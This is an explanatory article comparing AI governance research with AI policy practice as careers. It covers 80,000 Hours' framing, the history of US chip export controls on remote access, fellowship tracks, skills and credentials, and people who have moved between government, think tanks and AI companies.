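# AI governance research and AI policy practice as career tracks

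## What separates AI governance research from policy practice?

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, norms, institutions and company procedures that determine how people develop and use artificial intelligence. People do this work in universities, think tanks, government departments, legislatures and AI companies. Researchers mostly try to work out what a government or company should do, while practitioners mostly put it into effect by drafting bills, writing licensing rules, or running the checks that a company requires before it releases a model.

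80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has treated AI governance research and policy practice as two different kinds of job since 2017. Its interest in AI comes mainly from a worry about catastrophic risks from very capable systems, which influences which jobs it recommends. The distinction is career advice and isn't based on a survey of what people in the field do.

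### From one guide to three career reviews

*Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written in 2017 by Miles Brundage of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defines AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". Brundage chose "societal" over "governmental" because governments are not the only ones who make policy. The guide separates analysis and practice into two types of job. An "AI policy researcher" is an expert who advances the field's knowledge of the problems and possible remedies. An "AI policy practitioner" implements remedies, ideally from a senior post in a government or a major AI company. Brundage also named advocacy and recruitment as roles but left them mostly to other guides.

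Brundage recognized that the two tracks overlap, noting that one person can contribute some ideas and also implement some solutions. His lists of employers overlap too, so from the start, knowing where somebody worked did not settle which track they were on. Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy appear as places for both research and practice. His options for practice also include the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which most people would call an advocacy group.

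Brundage also expected research and practice to matter at different times. He thought that governments rarely came up with new ideas about advanced AI, and that practice on long-term issues would probably take years to become critical.

Four years later the charity combined both kinds of work into a single career path. In *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, Todd (2021) described research, which develops strategy and policy proposals, and implementation, which puts policy into practice, as "two overlapping activities". The two people used as career examples, Helen Toner and Ben Garfinkel, both worked at research institutes at the time.

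By 2026 that one path had become several. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* covers people who develop policies, judge whether they are politically and technically feasible, do technical studies that inform them, or forecast where AI is going. Its separate review, *AI policy in the US government*, starts by noting that much policy work happens "upstream of government", in research organisations and advocacy groups. The ideas produced there have an effect only when a member of Congress works them into a bill or a regulator turns them into an enforceable rule.

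80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* groups governance work by the knowledge it requires, which puts some research and some practice in the same category. Technical governance is governance work that needs technical knowledge of AI or chips. It includes proposing policies that fit how AI systems work, checking whether anyone could enforce them, and building the tests and audits they depend on. A think-tank analyst who studies how to measure a chip's performance and an official who writes that measure into a regulation both do technical governance.

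Practice inside AI companies is hard to place in this arrangement. The review of government work leaves it out, and the jobs appear instead under technical governance, in a list of company teams that handle security, policy, model evaluations and "responsible scaling" (the rules a company sets itself for building more capable models).

A finer scale, from 2022, has five steps and runs from foundational to applied work. Strategy research is about which goals are worth pursuing. It includes forecasting when very capable AI will arrive, since a slow plan to train a generation of experts makes little sense if that will happen soon. Tactics research is about finding plans that would serve a goal, such as ways to let outsiders check what AI developers claim about their own systems. Policy development turns a plan into a precise request, in wording that a particular authority could adopt. Advocacy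 includes working out who should make the request, to whom, and when. Implementation is what civil servants or company staff do to carry out the policy.

The two-way split is least accurate in the middle of this scale, most clearly for policy development. 80,000 Hours counts policy development as a form of research, but in its review of government work it includes "drafting language that holds up" in implementation. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a think tank analyst and a congressional committee staffer could spend the same week on the same clause. The split also leaves out advocacy altogether, and it groups people who estimate how fast computing power will grow with people who write model bills as "researchers", though they may have little to say to each other about their work.

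Policy practice also shapes research, which a split into thinking and doing leaves out. Advocates and officials find out which proposals a ministry can accept, and researchers who want to be useful revise their questions accordingly.

### One policy through both tracks: chip export controls

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China have lasted long enough to show governance research and policy practice alternating. 80,000 Hours uses the restrictions as an example in more than one of its reviews.

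In 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI, analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, began to study export controls on the technology. According to a review by 80,000 Hours, CSET researchers later testified to Congress about how useful controls on hardware might be, and the centre's founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security. The reports and testimony were research because CSET supplied analysis. It is unclear how much of the later policy they caused, and the same review says it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference.

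AI policy practice began in earnest in October 2022, when the US government first restricted chip exports. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Department of Commerce office that administers these controls, had to turn "advanced chip" into a definition a customs lawyer could apply, so they restricted chips above a performance threshold. Within months, 80,000 Hours recounts, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a new chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. This exposed a problem for both fields, because researchers had to find out which measure of a chip tracks what policymakers care about, and practitioners had to rewrite the rule.

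Another gap, unrelated to the threshold, was that a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could rent time on one through a cloud service or a data centre in a third country. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025 to deal with this. The House passed it by 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act*. Lawler and the congressional staff who worked on the text were doing policy practice.

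80,000 Hours describes that January 2026 vote as one to close the loophole. It gives the correct count but overstates what the bill would do. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the bill would authorise the government to extend export controls to remote access if it determined that the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Officials would still have to make that determination and write the controls. The bill also had not become law. The legislative tracker behind The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* shows it going to the Senate Banking Committee, with Senate passage still pending.

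Outside advocates then pushed for the bill. In June 2026, FDD Action endorsed it and its Senate counterpart in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it too wrote that the House bill "closes a dangerous loophole". This was advocacy rather than research or practice, because FDD Action was trying to get votes for a text that others had written.

The executive branch moved before the Senate did. In a release dated 15 November, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The wording is unusual, since BIS is the office that runs export controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that a week earlier the Treasury secretary had complained that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to a Singapore company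 suspected of diverting chips to China, and that President Trump acknowledged tension between the two departments. Settling which department writes a rule is also part of policy practice, though it rarely appears in published analysis.

The rule targets remote access to GPUs by controlling exports of the chips. Morrison Foerster's legal summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of computing capacity. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to the combined capacity of data centres networked to share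 resources and work as one. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the rule under the headline *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), which credits the rule, not the January vote, with closing the gap. The rule may not close the gap fully, because data centres under the threshold fall outside the new control. The threshold is also open to argument. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and on how linked sites are added up.

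On 18 November, the day before the rule came into force, Kurland (2026) examined its consequences for industry and for competition with China in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, written at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. CSET had studied export controls before the government wrote any on AI chips, whereas Kurland was assessing a text that officials had already finished.

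Congress is also still considering the subject. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the bills contains language on remote access to chips in overseas data centres. As of 4 December the defence bill had not passed, so the only remote-access control in force was the one the administration wrote.

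### Jobs that sit on the line

Each step in the chip story had a fairly clear owner. Many actual jobs do not, and the government research bodies show why.

80,000 Hours has lists of government and nonprofit research roles that sort organisations, but the organisations contain several kinds of job. It lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under "research roles within government". CAISI tests the most capable AI models available for risks to national security and develops standards for measuring what they can do. The research label seems right for a scientist there who measures whether a model helps with a cyberattack, since the result is a finding. A colleague who negotiates a standard that agencies or companies will then have to use is closer to practice. The same list includes an Energy Department office whose job is to coordinate AI work across the department and its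 laboratories, which is hard to call research at all. The charity's list of research nonprofits has the same problem, since it includes the Secure AI Project, which advocates for safety laws.

Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body known for testing models, has submitted projects to a fellowship track for non-research work.

Government agencies buy much of their analysis from outside contractors such as RAND. A RAND analyst who studies a question for a department is doing research, even if the department is the only reader and acts on the answer the following week.

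The division between research and practice also applies to company policy. Several AI developers have written safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. An outside scholar who advises on what a framework should contain is doing research, while an employee who writes the binding text, gets executives to agree to it and applies it to a release is doing policy practice, as a regulator would be. A company researcher who works out what level of capability should trigger a safeguard falls between the two. This researcher still produces analysis, but it may quickly become company policy.

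Outside evaluators are harder to classify as research or practice, especially since late 2026, when some of them began working inside AI companies. METR, which 80,000 Hours names as a leader in testing models for dangerous capabilities, is an independent organisation. Working inside a company does not by itself change what an evaluator produces, which is a judgement about a model or the company's conduct. But 80,000 Hours treats building evaluations and audits as part of implementation. This makes sense when a company has committed not to release a model until an evaluator has examined it, because the examination is then part of how the rule operates. The same test would be research if the evaluator were trying to learn something new about how models behave and nobody had to act on the result.

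### How training programmes draw the line

Fellowship programmes have to sort applicants, so they need a clear distinction between AI governance research and policy practice. Two of them use the same pair of labels but mean different things by them.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers three-month fellowships in London with a Research Track and an Applied Track. The Research Track suits people heading for roles in which "producing or consuming research or policy analysis" is a main duty. Read literally, "consuming" includes a civil servant whose job is mostly reading other people's reports. GovAI also recommends this track for anyone who wants to do policy-focused research or explain research to policymakers, because "researchers do their own policy engagement". The Applied Track is for non-research projects, and its intended applicants include people with experience in communications,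 operations, fundraising and programme management.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, separates research from applied work in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. Research Track fellows take one question from scoping to a publishable report. Applied Track fellows do "hands-on policy work rather than a single research output", and their projects change as events do. IAPS recommends the Applied Track to researchers who want to become practitioners. Former fellows have run policy workshops, helped assess grant applications and collaborated on policy memos.

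Policy memos are the clearest example of how programmes label the same work differently. IAPS gives them as an example of applied work, while GovAI lists them first among the things its research fellows might write. Each programme describes its own fellows accurately, but a reader who took "applied" to mean "practice" would be misled by both. Much of the work on these tracks, such as assessing grants or organising events, supports the field without making policy in any government or company.

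AI governance research and policy practice differ in the main product of the job, whatever the employer or job title. Governance research mainly produces analysis of what governments or AI companies should do about AI, and why. Policy practice mainly produces or administers laws, rules, budgets or company procedures. Nearly all policy practice happens inside governments and companies, because they have the power to adopt such measures. An analyst who briefs officials on her own findings is still a researcher, while someone whose whole job is to persuade those officials to support a policy is an advocate. To classify a particular vacancy, it helps to ask what someone in the post would produce in a good year, and whether anybody would be obliged to follow it.

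## What does each track demand, and how can you test your fit?

Whether somebody suits governance research or policy practice depends mostly on how they like to spend a working day, though formal rules exclude some people from government jobs. Nearly all the published guidance is expert opinion. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* draws on conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals, and its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) draws on three surveys of people the charity considers experts. Neither includes data on how people fared after taking the advice, so a claim such as "research suits independent workers" is only an informed impression.

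With practice split between governments and companies, the tracks compare roughly like this:

| | Governance research | Practice in government | Practice in an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily work | Reading, writing and revising, often on one project for months | Briefings, drafts and urgent requests on many issues | Meetings with technical staff, internal memos, comments on drafts |
| Skills | Choosing questions, clear writing, judgement | Knowing institutions, earning trust | Writing, technical fluency, persuading colleagues |
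| Useful experience | Earlier research of any kind | A congressional office, agency, state government or campaign | Varied, with written work to show |
| Credentials | Some jobs require a master's or PhD | Few in Congress, more elsewhere | No standard degree |
| Conditions | Independent work, modest pay | Long hours, low job security, limits by citizenship and sometimes party | High pay, less freedom to publish |
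| Learning whether it worked | Slowly, if ever | Soon for whether a policy passes, slowly for whether it helps | Often visible only to colleagues |

### Choosing questions and writing up answers

Much of a researcher's difficulty lies in choosing a question. 80,000 Hours advises picking questions that matter and that the researcher can make progress on, but these aims conflict. Whether governments should slow AI development matters a great deal, but no analyst will settle it in six months. A regulator could use the answer to a smaller question, such as what an inspector would need to see in a data centre to confirm that nobody there is training a large model. Many important questions in the field aren't clearly defined yet, so researchers also have to decide, with little information, exactly what they are asking.

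The rest is largely reading and writing. In TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025), an engineer who became a policy intern describes the work as following reports, hearings and academic studies and producing analysis. In *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, written while he worked at OpenAI, Brundage (2024) calls written output "in some sense the currency of AI policy". Before he managed a team, he spent more of his time leading single projects from start to finish, which typically took some months. He also thinks that many AI policy papers are too abstract to help any particular decision-maker or appear after they would have helped most.

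80,000 Hours considers prior research experience the most important qualification for research work. It counts coursework, internships and independent projects, so people can start gaining experience before anyone hires them. Because most research is fairly independent, 80,000 Hours thinks people who need to work very closely with a team should mostly look elsewhere. Think-tank work is less solitary, since the most effective think tanks build trust with officials and their staff so that findings reach the right person in time to help.

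Researchers may never learn whether their work mattered, and any results take a long time to appear. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Selee said that if we judge think tanks by whether they get policy implemented, most "would probably fail most of the time". Someone who needs to see results every year would find this work hard.

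### Congress, the agencies and the White House

Practice in government depends more on other people. Elected officials can't become experts on every issue, so they rely on people they trust. 80,000 Hours says that becoming one of those people depends partly on knowledge and partly on being likeable. Practitioners also need to know which agency does what, who the key staff are, and what is politically possible at a given moment. They learn much of this on the job. Working conditions differ a good deal between the three main workplaces.

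Congress hires staff early in their careers, but weeks of more than 60 hours are common when it is in session, according to 80,000 Hours, and entry-level pay is poor. A junior staffer in a member's personal office may cover a very wide range of issues, of which AI is only one, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting. A strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* also lists having to work on policies one disagrees with as a drawback, which may trouble people more than the hours do if they took the job to advance a single cause.

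Federal agencies suit a different temperament, and their jobs often reward technical expertise and an ability to get things through a bureaucracy. Fit also depends on the office, because agency staff run laboratory experiments, design research programmes and manage defence contracts. Most agency employees are civil servants, who stay when the administration changes. Hiring is opaque, and applicants often wait months for a reply. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior post usually takes so long. It is more positive about civil service jobs for people who already have substantial career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that help in later jobs).

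Most of the White House's roughly 2,000 staff arrive after years in Congress, agencies or think tanks. All of them, including the nonpartisan majority, have to advance the administration's policies whether or not they agree with them. The president's team chooses the political appointees, who leave when the administration ends, if not before. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours, said that the pace of a day there "can change at a moment's notice". State governments are easier to enter and often give people responsibility sooner, but work in their legislatures can be just as intense. Texas, for example, does most of its lawmaking in five months every two years.

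Some barriers have nothing to do with ability. Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Many national security posts and most White House jobs also require a security clearance, which only citizens can get. A clearance can take from months to more than a year, and current illegal drug use generally disqualifies an applicant, including marijuana use in states that have legalized it. Party affiliation matters too, since almost everyone who works in Congress works for one party and stays with it. Outside Congress, a political donation or membership in a partisan student group can help with one party and hurt with the other, especially for jobs with heavy vetting.

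80,000 Hours also warns that government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance paths, because governments are powerful and slow to change course. A harmful policy is therefore much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. Officials might tie AI safety to one political camp, reassure the public about risks that are not under control, or suppress a technology that would have done a lot of good. The argument is persuasive about officials but slightly understates the risk from research, because a bad report can become a bad policy if someone in government adopts it.

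Practitioners can see whether a bill passed or a rule took effect, which is feedback researchers often lack, but this doesn't show whether the policy did any good. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, and deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while the increase came from illegally produced fentanyl. Practitioners also risk burnout. Government staff work long hours and often have to rebuild relationships as colleagues and bosses leave.

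### Policy jobs inside AI companies

Some company staff write and run the procedures for releasing models to the public, while others do governance research or deal with governments. Brundage said he spent his days at OpenAI in meetings about research and deployment, reading other teams' updates, writing internal memos, and commenting on drafts. His team included people from political science, law, computer science, economics and philosophy. No single credential would have convinced him that an applicant could add value, so interviews and written work mattered a lot.

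The main attraction of working at an AI company is access. Staff can use stronger models than outsiders can, and they work near the people whose behaviour a safety procedure has to change. A procedure can also spread to other companies. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar frameworks within the following year, though this would be hard to prove.

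Company employees give up some independence in exchange. Brundage notes that they generally have less choice than academics over what they work on, and find it harder to publish because readers may take their papers as the company's official position. They may get no public credit for important work. Outsiders will rarely see them as neutral, though they may consider them informed.

The main objection to working at an AI company is that these companies are racing to build systems that could cause a catastrophe, and most jobs there help them go faster. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very strong against jobs in sales, fundraising or making models more capable. It makes an exception for some jobs aimed directly at reducing risk, including safety procedures and information security, and thinks a few of these may be among the most valuable jobs anywhere. It is less comfortable with company staff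 who help shape government policy, because their employer has an interest in the rules that will bind it and its competitors.

Other objections concern the job's effect on employees. They may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do. High pay that rewards staying makes it harder to leave, and a financial stake in the company can worry later employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours last revised its review substantially in August 2024, so its verdicts on particular companies are old, but these pressures don't depend on which company is ahead.

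The charity's overall recommendation on these jobs is "it's complicated". It thinks they suit people who understand the risks well, can follow tight security practices and resist social pressure, and have enough savings to quit.

### What a degree or an internship is worth

80,000 Hours thinks a PhD is usually a poor choice for someone who wants a career in US policy, because it can take six years or more and has limited benefit outside academia and some technical niches. It makes exceptions for people who have already started one, would do it in the UK, where it takes less time, want particular executive branch jobs where a PhD is valued, or are aiming at research-heavy work outside US policy. In its review of government careers, 80,000 Hours also says that policy master's degrees, law degrees and relevant PhDs are often required or strongly preferred for senior posts. This is compatible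 with its advice on PhDs, since a degree can help someone's career and still take too long to be worth doing.

Brundage is more relaxed about PhDs, suggesting that anyone with the time and some serious interest should apply, because they can drop out later and keep the skills and standing they've gained. His advice leans towards research careers, where a PhD helps more, and this may explain much of the difference.

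Long degrees look worse to people who expect powerful AI soon. If officials make the most important AI policy decisions in the next three to five years, someone who starts a six-year PhD in autumn 2027 will still be a student at the time, because they won't finish until 2033. For people who expect this, 80,000 Hours suggests a shorter or part-time master's, a fellowship, or a congressional job that needs only a bachelor's degree. It still recommends building some career capital unless a person is highly confident that AI as capable as humans will arrive almost immediately, and it says that urgency should rarely be the deciding reason to skip a policy master's that someone otherwise wants.

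A policy master's is the default degree in Washington. It usually takes two years, and students at universities in the city can often work in policy at the same time. The top programmes charge about $31,000 to $66,000 a year before financial aid, according to 80,000 Hours, which recommends working for one to three years before enrolling. A law degree takes three full-time years and makes most sense for people who want to be government lawyers or shape policy through legal advocacy. Employers in think tanks and the executive branch care more about graduate degrees than congressional offices do. The University of Virginia's *Careers Capitol Hill* lists a bachelor's degree as the entry requirement for jobs on the Hill and describes networking as frequently the key to getting one.

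A congressional intern may spend much of the time answering phones and do no work on AI. The internship is still valued highly in Washington because the intern meets people there and sees how it works. Publications matter most for research jobs, though 80,000 Hours says one substantive, widely read analysis of a technical policy issue can also quickly establish someone as a credible voice in government circles.

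Technical knowledge is scarce enough in policy that even a bachelor's degree in computer science often impresses people in Washington. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (2026) says a technical background counts for more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that the most useful technical people are those who can explain a concept to a senator's staffer. Technical people who move into policy organisations or government take a pay cut, and the gap with industry pay widens with seniority.

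### Cheap tests

People can test their fit for research by doing some. 80,000 Hours suggests responding to existing work on AI policy or analysing a question that few people have looked at, then posting the piece on a blog and asking for comments from people whose judgement the writer respects. If the feedback isn't positive after a month or so and progress is slow, the charity advises against putting much more time into research alone.

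Many researchers need mentors and colleagues to do their best work, so somebody who gets nowhere alone may still do well in a fellowship or a graduate programme. A month is also a short trial, since busy experts can take weeks to reply to a stranger. Several small pieces are therefore a better test than one long paper, and Brundage suggests book reviews, conference summaries and comments on recent papers as pieces that don't need a big new idea.

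Job applications can also test your fit, because many employers set a sample task. In 80,000 Hours' *High impact roles hire differently*, a staff member at the charity describes an applicant who began a five-hour editing test on AI governance for another organisation, had a headache and a sense of dread after the first hour, and withdrew. The applicant ruled out that job in an hour, though one bad hour of editing doesn't show that a person would hate research.

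The easiest way to test your fit for government practice is to talk to people. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations over coffee aren't unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington or work out which role might fit. These conversations are also a sample of the work, so whether the tenth interests you as much as the first is some evidence of fit. The method is less reliable for company jobs, because current employees mostly believe in what their company is doing. People who have left, or who turned down an offer, may be more useful to ask.

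An internship shows what the hours and office politics are like, but not everyone can afford one. In *How I got an entry level role in Congress*, a congressional staffer explains that their parents' support let them take several unpaid internships and then gave them time to look for the right job. Congressional offices now have money to pay interns.

Working on a campaign tests whether someone can stand partisan work, and it can lead to a congressional job if the candidate wins. It also marks the person as belonging to one party. The November 2026 midterms have just taken place, and the weeks after an election are a good time to look for work in the House because new members have to staff their offices quickly.

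### An invented case

Farida is a hypothetical person who has just finished a master's degree in machine learning. She writes well, dislikes networking, and has neither US citizenship nor a green card. She wants to work on US policy towards AI chips.

Nationality affects a candidate's options more than temperament does. Without US citizenship, she can't get a security clearance, and most federal agency and White House jobs are closed to her. Congress usually requires citizenship too, with exceptions mostly for green card holders. If she wants to work in policy practice soon, her own country's government or an AI company is a better option. Many US think tanks hire non-citizens, though she would still need a visa that lets her work there.

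Farida could test her fit now by spending a month on a short paper. The Commerce Department's export-control office is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 on its November rule on remote access to AI chips, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers have suggested commenting on how the rule adds up linked data centres. Her paper could address how an exporter would tell whether two sites work as one, which is a narrow question that uses her training. She could submit it as a comment and also send it to several people who know chips or export law, since the department may never reply.

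If two or three of them engage with the argument and she enjoys fixing the problems they found, she should apply for junior research jobs and fellowships in technical governance. If nobody replies, she has learned little about her ability and should try again with a supervisor. If the replies are good but she hated the month, an engineering job would suit her better and will pay more.

She should also find out what she dislikes about networking. A would-be practitioner might have 20 or 30 conversations with researchers and former officials, but she would need only five to learn whether she dislikes explaining chips to people who want to understand them or only dislikes receptions. If she dislikes the explaining, even think-tank work will be uncomfortable, and a more technical job measuring AI systems might suit her better. She doesn't need a PhD to learn any of this. If she later wants a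 research career outside US policy, one of 80,000 Hours' exceptions would apply to her, and a shorter British doctorate would be the one to consider.

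## How do people move between research and practice?

Researchers have their best chance of a political job in Washington when a new president takes office. The incoming team has about 4,000 posts to fill across the executive branch, roughly 225 of them in the White House, and 80,000 Hours says the team often recruits from think tanks that share its views. Senior appointees may bring junior researchers with them into entry-level political jobs, which are hard to get early in a career without such a connection.

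Fellowships, which don't depend on an election, place people in government for a limited period and let them skip many of the usual hiring hurdles, though many require an advanced degree. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about emerging technology in government offices and think tanks, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science runs a much older fellowship program for scientists and engineers.

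A secondment, in which an employer temporarily lends someone to another organisation, is less risky than changing jobs because the researcher can return to their employer. GovAI's Research Scholars hold one-year visiting posts, and some have spent part of that year on secondment to governments. Others have contributed to AI companies' safety frameworks.

In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency take a specialist on secondment from a university or think tank, which typically keeps paying the salary. Benjamin Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, joined the Biden White House this way. Georgetown paid him and the government reimbursed it each month, according to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Jason Matheny, the official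 who hired him, was CSET's founding director.

AI companies hire researchers too, and Brundage went from Oxford to OpenAI.

### Jason Matheny and Dean Ball

80,000 Hours uses Matheny as an example of where policy research can lead, but he had already worked in government before he founded the think tank CSET. According to his official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), he had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. After CSET, he returned to government to lead White House policy on technology and national security. In July 2022 he became president and chief executive of RAND, which still listed him in that post in 2026.

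An analyst who has written a few good reports on chips shouldn't expect the same path, because Matheny presumably knew how agencies worked long before he reached the White House. He brought knowledge of the subject from CSET, along with a colleague, Buchanan, who shared that knowledge.

Dean Ball better fits the usual picture of a think-tank writer who goes into government. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* reports that he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025. He had left by August, when the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, announced his return in *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025).

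*What It's Like to Work at the White House*, published in Ball's newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, describes his four months there. He brought his skill as a writer to the job. He spent much of his first two weeks or so drafting the administration's AI Action Plan, and the final document was not very different from his draft. He calls writing the draft by far the easiest part of the process.

He had to learn clearance, the process of getting every relevant agency to agree to a text by a deadline. He first had to work out which agencies those were and find someone useful in each. Then he had to understand what each person and agency wanted, and where those wants conflicted. He tried to settle the main points privately, so that participants could use the formal meeting to ratify them and work through the details. His first such meeting was a disaster, and a more experienced colleague saved it.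 By the second or third, he was getting better at it.

He also had to get used to answering quickly. On the first day, a staffer might have 20 or 30 minutes to think about a request, such as how a department should spend $27 million of leftover technology money within three months. By the end of the first month, it was five minutes at most. That pace would shock a researcher accustomed to working on one question for months.

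The president had already ordered the plan Ball was writing, an advantage most newcomers lack. His account may therefore make the work look easier than it is for an adviser proposing an idea that no one has requested. When he left, Ball told Lawfare that people in the White House have to be honest about what they can do extraordinarily well.

In June 2026, Ball told Axios that he would move from the think tank to OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, which would work on the company's policy positions and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). Internal governance is policy practice, so if the job matches this description, he will have worked as a practitioner in both a government and a company within about a year.

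### From government back to research

Many people with careers in government spend some time at RAND or another contractor. 80,000 Hours says some do it early to build career capital, and others when their party is out of power. Former officials can stay close to the work there while they wait. People who leave the White House also often go to think tanks, and some later return to government in more senior jobs.

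Fellowships bring in officials too. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* profiles 28 people, including ten senior fellows. At least seven of those ten had worked for a national government or served in its armed forces. The others were a professor of public administration, a former UNESCO and OECD official, and a German politician.

Calvin Duff, one of the senior fellows, has spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, where he led reporting on national security trials in Hong Kong and trained for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese. In an earlier fellowship at GovAI, he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on very powerful AI, which he could hardly have done without the language skills from his policy work.

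Some officials who join research institutes do practical work there instead of research. Yvette Bourcicot drew on her experience as a senior Army official responsible for personnel policy during her fellowship. IAPS says she worked with a nonprofit to help implement state AI safety laws and brought senior people together to develop ways of verifying claims about AI.

People can also learn about the other track without leaving their jobs. GovAI runs a free 12-week programme in Washington for government and think-tank staff, which takes about five hours a week, mostly reading. Participants can list it on a CV only if they attend nine sessions, write a short memo or op-ed and pass an oral exam.

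### Where fellows go afterwards

GovAI and IAPS advertise where their people have worked but give no numbers, so readers can't tell what share of fellows ended up in practice. GovAI's list includes the National Security Council, the Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers places where alumni, affiliates and staff have experience, so some may have worked there before they came to GovAI. IAPS reports that alumni have taken full-time jobs in industry, government and think tanks, but it names only nonprofits and think tanks, seven in all.

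Even exact shares would need careful interpretation, because some fellows already work in government when they start. Ben Carroll, a 2026 IAPS senior fellow, works at the UK AI Security Institute, and Fabio Garcia, another fellow, is a Marine Corps pilot. If both were still in those jobs a year later, they could be listed as "in government" in a table of outcomes even though the fellowship had not moved them there. Duff could also be counted twice, as a success for both GovAI and IAPS.

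The programmes also choose applicants who already seem likely to do well. IAPS selects for good judgement and strongly encourages people with policy, technical, academic or government backgrounds to apply. Such people might well have found policy jobs without the fellowship. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and follow both groups for a few years. Counting how many fellows have policy jobs at the end of the three months would be too early, since more than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks.

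### Federal entry programmes in late 2026

The Presidential Management Fellowship, a well-known way into the US government that had recruited people with advanced degrees since 1977, has closed, though 80,000 Hours still listed it in mid-2026. President Trump ordered an end to it in February 2025. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, cancelled the announcement of that year's finalists and repealed the programme's regulations in August (*Sunset of the Pathways Presidential Management Fellows Program*, 2025).

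OPM had expected about 330 fellows to complete the programme each year. It argued that agencies could recruit the same people through their programmes for interns and recent graduates, and estimated savings of at least $3.7 million a year. Those programmes remain, but applicants have lost a central competition that about 30 agencies used each year.

The administration's main new scheme is Tech Force, which brings early-career technologists into agencies for two years. OPM assesses applicants and compiles a shared list that agencies can hire from, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The scheme has grown more slowly than planned toward its goal of 1,000 people in the first cohort. It launched in December 2025, 10 people had started work by May and about 60 by June, and in November OPM's director put the number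 at about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer said that onboarding takes a long time even when candidates are available.

Tech Force doesn't replace the old fellowship for policy graduates, because it recruits technologists, while the fellowship took people from many disciplines. Tech Force may suit an engineer who wants to learn how an agency works before moving into technical governance.

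The US Digital Corps is a smaller scheme of the same kind. The General Services Administration hired its fellows and lent them to other agencies, after asking both fellows and agencies what they wanted (LawAI, *US Tech Force*). The Corps graduated its largest class in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*), but that doesn't mean it is still recruiting. OPM wants at least a third of the government's external hires to be early-career workers, Newhouse (2026) reported in August in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*.

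### What makes crossing hard

Slow hiring and security clearances delay moves into government, but ties to one party can rule people out of political posts while the other party holds the White House. A former employer can have a similar effect, as happened to Collin Burns in April 2026.

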